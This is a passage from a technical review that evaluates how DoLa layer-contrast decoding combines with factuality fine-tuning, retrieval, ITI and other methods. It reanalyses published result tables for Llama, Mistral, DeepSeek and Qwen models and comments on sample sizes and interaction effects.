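where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and λ sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse one does. This too is a contrast between two sets of predictions, but here a fact-checker has marked which answer is more accurate. DoLa has no such information.

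The table gives the percentage of correct claims. "Neither" means a model that learned the task format from examples but did not receive the preference training.

| Model and task | Neither | DoLa | Fine-tuning | Both | Gain from DoLa after fine-tuning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 | +5.2 | −13.4 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 63.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 | 76.7 | +6.0 | +11.4 |
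| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 63.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 | +1.1 | −4.4 |

DoLa raised the fine-tuned model's score in three of the four cases. Tian and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may work through complementary mechanisms, though they say their evaluation is not comprehensive. The results give limited support for this. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains only for Llama 1 on medical questions, where DoLa alone lowered the score. On Llama 1 biographies, DoLa added 18.6 points before fine-tuning and 5.2 after it. Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, because the two separate gains would have added up to a score of 99.8.

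The claim counts weaken the case further. On Llama 1 biographies, adding DoLa cut false claims from 3.75 to 2.00 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 14.8 to 12.4. On Llama 2 biographies, it led to fewer true claims and more false ones. Only the Llama 1 medical answers clearly improved on both measures.

The test was probably small, too. Tian and colleagues set aside 59 people and 50 medical conditions for testing, with six questions on each condition. However, 31 of the 32 average claim counts behind the table equal a whole number divided by 32, after rounding, which suggests that each average covers only 32 answers. If so, DoLa's gain on the Llama 2 medical questions comes from one more true claim and one fewer false one among 512. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, an average over 32 has a standard error of about 3.5, and none of DoLa's four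 effects on the fine-tuned models is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The evidence for the gain from fine-tuning alone is stronger. Human raters compared Llama 1's answers before and after fine-tuning and found that accuracy rose from 58 to 85 per cent on biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent on medical questions. They did not rate the combination with DoLa.

The study has no score for DoLa combined with fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B-Chat, the only instruction-tuned model it tested. DoLa alone raised accuracy on biographies from 74.8 to 80.2 per cent but lowered it on medical questions from 63.6 to 58.2. Fine-tuning alone raised both, to 83.1 and 68.2. The study therefore doesn't show whether adding DoLa after fine-tuning helps a chat model.

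### Later factuality training

Factuality training has developed since then, but no later study appears to have added DoLa or SLED to a model trained this way and reported all four scores. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined how ordinary instruction training makes models less factual. Its method identifies which requests need facts and trains for accuracy only on those. With Llama 2 70B, it raised FActScore by 5.6 points over a standard training recipe, and a judge preferred its answers about as often as the standard model's.

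In a pilot study in the same paper, retrieval made a model's answers more accurate, but fine-tuning the model to prefer those answers made it less accurate. Llama 2 7B had a FActScore of 39.1 on biographies, and 55.4 when it could read retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using the passage-based biographies as the better answers and those written without passages as the worse ones. FActScore fell to 23.5, and false claims rose from 22 to 35 per biography. This probably happened because the passage-based answers contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to state such details without knowing them. Training on answers written without passages, ranked by accuracy, raised FActScore to 41.6. The pilot has no score for the fine-tuned model reading passages, so the combined effect of retrieval and fine-tuning is also unmeasured.

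More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that DPO can exploit this by making answers much shorter. In Tian and colleagues' test, Llama 1 biographies shrank from about 26 claims with neither change to 14 with both. Comparisons of combined methods should therefore report the number of true claims as well as the share of claims that are true.

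The gains may also overlap if factuality training makes a model more confident, as preference training did in Huang and colleagues' measurements, because DoLa would then have fewer alternatives to choose from.

### When memory competes with a document

Decoding changes and retrieval can work against each other. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would still use new information from their prompts after factuality methods had been applied to them. It used Llama 2 7B-Chat and 13B-Chat on MQuAKE, a set of questions that each require several steps. The prompt contains a false "edit", and a correct answer has to follow from it. One edit makes Stan Lee the creator of the TV show *WWE Velocity* and German the official language of the United States. When asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's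 creator is a citizen, the model should answer "German".

Besides DoLa, model contrast and ICD, which contrasts the model with one trained to hallucinate, the team tested two methods that change a model's internal activations as it generates text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of the attention heads that best separate true from false statements. TruthX makes a similar shift in a space learned by a separate network. Self-Eval instead uses preference training to improve factuality. The table gives accuracy with ten worked examples in the prompt and with MeLLo, which splits the question into steps and checks each provisional answer against the retrieved edits.

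| Method | 7B-Chat, examples | 7B-Chat, MeLLo | 13B-Chat, examples | 13B-Chat, MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 54.5 | 86.1 | 63.8 |
| DoLa | 66.5 | 39.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 |
| Model contrast, 13B minus 7B | – | – | 67.1 | 38.6 |
| ICD | 64.9 | 29.8 | 72.4 | 39.5 |
| ITI | 67.5 | 31.5 | 74.2 | 34.5 |
| TruthX | 32.7 | 22.6 | – | – |
| Self-Eval | 57.8 | – | 55.8 | – |

Every method lowered accuracy. DoLa lost 15 to 16 points with the worked examples, and 15 and 28 points with MeLLo. The preference-trained models lost 24 and 30 points with the examples, so the losses are not limited to decoding methods. These losses are calculated from the published accuracies because the paper's own figures for the declines mix percentage points with relative percentages.

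As with NQ-Swap, a lower score here means that the model follows false statements less often. This does harm only when the document is more reliable than the model's memory. But DoLa did not always make up for the loss with better recall. In the same paper, 7B-Chat has a FActScore of 63.8 under ordinary decoding and 61.3 with DoLa.

Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to greater confidence in remembered facts. They measured the probabilities of words that distinguish the new answer from the remembered one. On 7B-Chat without any of the methods, the new answer's words were more probable by about 34 points on average. Three of the methods reduced this gap to between 8 and 24 points, and with TruthX the remembered answer's words were more probable on average.

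Layer contrast could produce this effect if the document influences a model's predictions in earlier layers than its memorized knowledge does. Suppose a middle layer gives the document's answer, "German", a probability of 0.50 and the memorized answer, "English", 0.05. By the final layer, "German" is at 0.55 and memorized knowledge has increased "English" to 0.35. Greedy decoding chooses "German". DoLa divides the final probabilities by the earlier ones, which gives 1.1 for "German" and 7 for "English", so it chooses "English". The plausibility threshold does not prevent this, because both words are probable enough to pass it.

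In *LFD*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) report some evidence for this order of events. (This is a different Sun from the one behind the controlled study of Llama 3.) They removed the passage containing the answer from Llama 2 7B's prompts and measured how much each layer changed. The effect on attention grew through the middle layers, peaked at layer 21 of 32 and then declined moderately. They conclude that the middle layers take in outside information and the last few draw more on memory. The decline is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, since a model may attend less to a passage because it has already processed it.

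Some of the losses that Bi and colleagues found may have other causes. They count an answer as unfaithful if it does not follow the format of the examples, so a method that only disturbed the format would also score lower. DoLa's usual repetition penalty may also have contributed, because it can make it harder to copy an answer from the prompt. Bi and colleagues do not state what penalty they used.

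Results on Llama 3 also suggest that the loss is not general. *DeCoRe* tested DoLa on NQ-Swap, where the documents contain false answers. DoLa changed the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by less than half a point and lowered that of the 70B version by 0.1 to 0.9 points. If DoLa's premature layer contains almost no information in these models, as earlier measurements suggest, subtracting its predictions would strengthen neither the influence of the model's memory nor that of the document.

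### Layer contrast with retrieved passages

Most retrieval systems are meant to supply true passages, so ordinary questions are a better guide to everyday use. Sun and colleagues tested DoLa on four models, supplying passages that included those needed to answer each question. 2WikiMultihopQA, like HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several passages, and RGB tests how well models use retrieved text. Each cell gives accuracy under greedy decoding, then with DoLa.

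| Model | Natural Questions | RGB | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 57.5 → 58.1 | 89.0 → 87.3 | 42.4 → 40.0 | 29.0 → 25.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 → 61.4 | 89.0 → 89.0 | 58.8 → 58.8 | 53.9 → 52.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.5 → 37.6 | 82.3 → 50.3 | 38.8 → 31.0 | 26.1 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 → 71.7 | 95.7 → 95.3 | 67.6 → 67.7 | 62.5 → 60.6 |

DoLa lowered ten of the sixteen scores and raised four by at most 2 points. Here, a lower score means more wrong answers. The largest losses were on DeepSeek 7B, which also lost 15 points on RGB when the team added a randomly chosen layer's predictions instead of subtracting any. That model may be sensitive to any use of its middle layers.

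The team's own method, LFD, is nearly the reverse of DoLa. It chooses a later layer that seems to rely little on memory and adds that layer's log-probabilities to the final layer's. This raised all sixteen scores, usually by a few points but by as much as 17 on DeepSeek. The result comes from the method's inventors, but it is what we would expect if middle layers hold useful information from the passages. The study has no scores without passages, so it cannot show how DoLa's effect changes when retrieval is added.

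*DeCoRe* does have all four, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions. Its method switches off attention heads that copy information from the prompt and subtracts the predictions of the resulting weaker model. The table shows results for the version with a fixed contrast weight.

| Decoding | No document | One supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.0 | 69.7 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 29.2 | 69.7 |
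| DoLa, upper layers | 29.2 | 69.5 |
| ITI | 22.1 | 56.2 |
| DeCoRe, fixed weight | 29.4 | 70.6 |

Providing the document raised the score by about 41 points. DoLa changed the score by no more than 0.2 points with or without the document, so there was no DoLa gain for retrieval to add to or cancel. ITI lowered the score by 7 points without the document and 13.5 with it, an interaction of −6.6. As a share of right answers, though, the loss was smaller with the document (19 per cent) than without it (24 per cent). ITI seems to have made this model worse at answering questions in general, which may also explain part of ITI's losses in Bi and colleagues' experiment.

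Model contrast did worse than DoLa in the same study. With the document supplied, subtracting the 8B model's predictions lowered the score of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 71.1 to 65.8. This may be because the smaller model is also given the document, so the contrast does little for the document's answer and favours answers that only the larger model learned in training.

A hybrid method takes the earlier layer from a run without the documents, which avoids strengthening the model's memory. Qiu, Ou and colleagues tested a version that picks this layer by DoLa's divergence rule in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024). This version resembles context-aware decoding more than DoLa, although their results label it "DoLa". The retriever supplied five Wikipedia passages per question, which did not always contain the answer. Each cell shows the result for ordinary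 decoding with the passages, then for the hybrid.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6 → 38.7 | 52.5 → 68.2 | 16.0 → 35.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.0 → 27.3 | 66.8 → 45.2 | 29.8 → 21.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 → 46.2 | 73.5 → 74.4 | 47.7 → 46.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.4 → 52.3 | 79.9 → 81.4 | 50.5 → 49.5 |

Llama 2 7B gained a lot, but its baseline was very low, and its contrast weight was 5, compared with 0.25 for the other models. Llama 2 13B lost 8 to 22 points. The two newer models gained about a point on TriviaQA and otherwise stayed the same or lost about a point. The 1.4-point gain for Llama 3 is probably real, since the test has 7,993 questions. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports larger improvements from contrasting retrieved documents with one another, especially when they conflict,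 but this method doesn't contrast layers either.

Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval*, combined DoLa with retrieval in a different order. LLaMA-7B first answered a medical question, with or without DoLa. A program then flagged doubtful words, partly by using DoLa's own measure, the divergence between the final layer and earlier ones. It looked up the related facts in a medical database and corrected the text. Niu and colleagues report that the correction improved truthfulness. This may be a safer way to combine the two methods, because the model never reads the retrieved facts and so layer contrast cannot make it ignore them.

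For law, *CoCoLex* (2025) describes a method that mixes the model's predictions with a second distribution over words it could copy from the retrieved text. The less confident the model is, the more weight the copied words get. In tests on five legal data sets, earlier context-aware methods helped with short outputs but struggled with long ones, and adding AdaCAD to the copying method improved results further. No one seems to have published a comparable test of DoLa on legal questions.

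### Combining decoding methods with one another

Qiu and colleagues fully test two decoding changes. The first runs the model on each retrieved passage separately and gives more weight to the passages that leave it least uncertain. The second is an input contrast that runs the model without the passages and subtracts the predictions of the most uncertain later layer. The table averages accuracy over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

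| Model | Neither | Weighted passages | Contrast | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.4 | 35.9 | 49.7 | 47.8 | −8.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 49.2 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.8 | −0.3 |

On Llama 2 7B, combining contrast with the weighting did worse than contrast alone, so the two changes seem largely to correct the same errors. On Llama 2 13B, the combination kept most of both gains. On the two newer models, contrast added almost nothing with or without the weighting, so the near-zero interaction between the two changes means little. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these models' own memory interferes less when the prompt includes passages.

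There is less evidence for the better-known factuality methods. No independent team appears to have published all four scores for SLED combined with DoLa, or for either method combined with ITI. SLED and DoLa both use the difference between earlier layers and the final layer, so their gains would probably overlap.

ITI with DoLa has a less obvious difficulty. Suppose ITI shifts the activations below DoLa's premature layer, and the shift passes unchanged through the layers above. It then adds the same amount, v(x), to the logit of token x in both layers. With f(x) for the final logit and e(x) for the earlier one, DoLa ranks the tokens that pass its threshold by

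[f(x) + v(x)] − [e(x) + v(x)] = f(x) − e(x)

and the intervention drops out of the ranking, though it can still affect which tokens pass. Real layers would alter the shift as it passes through them, so the cancellation would be partial. DoLa might cancel less of it with a premature layer below the edited heads, and an experiment that varied this layer would show how much the order of the two matters.
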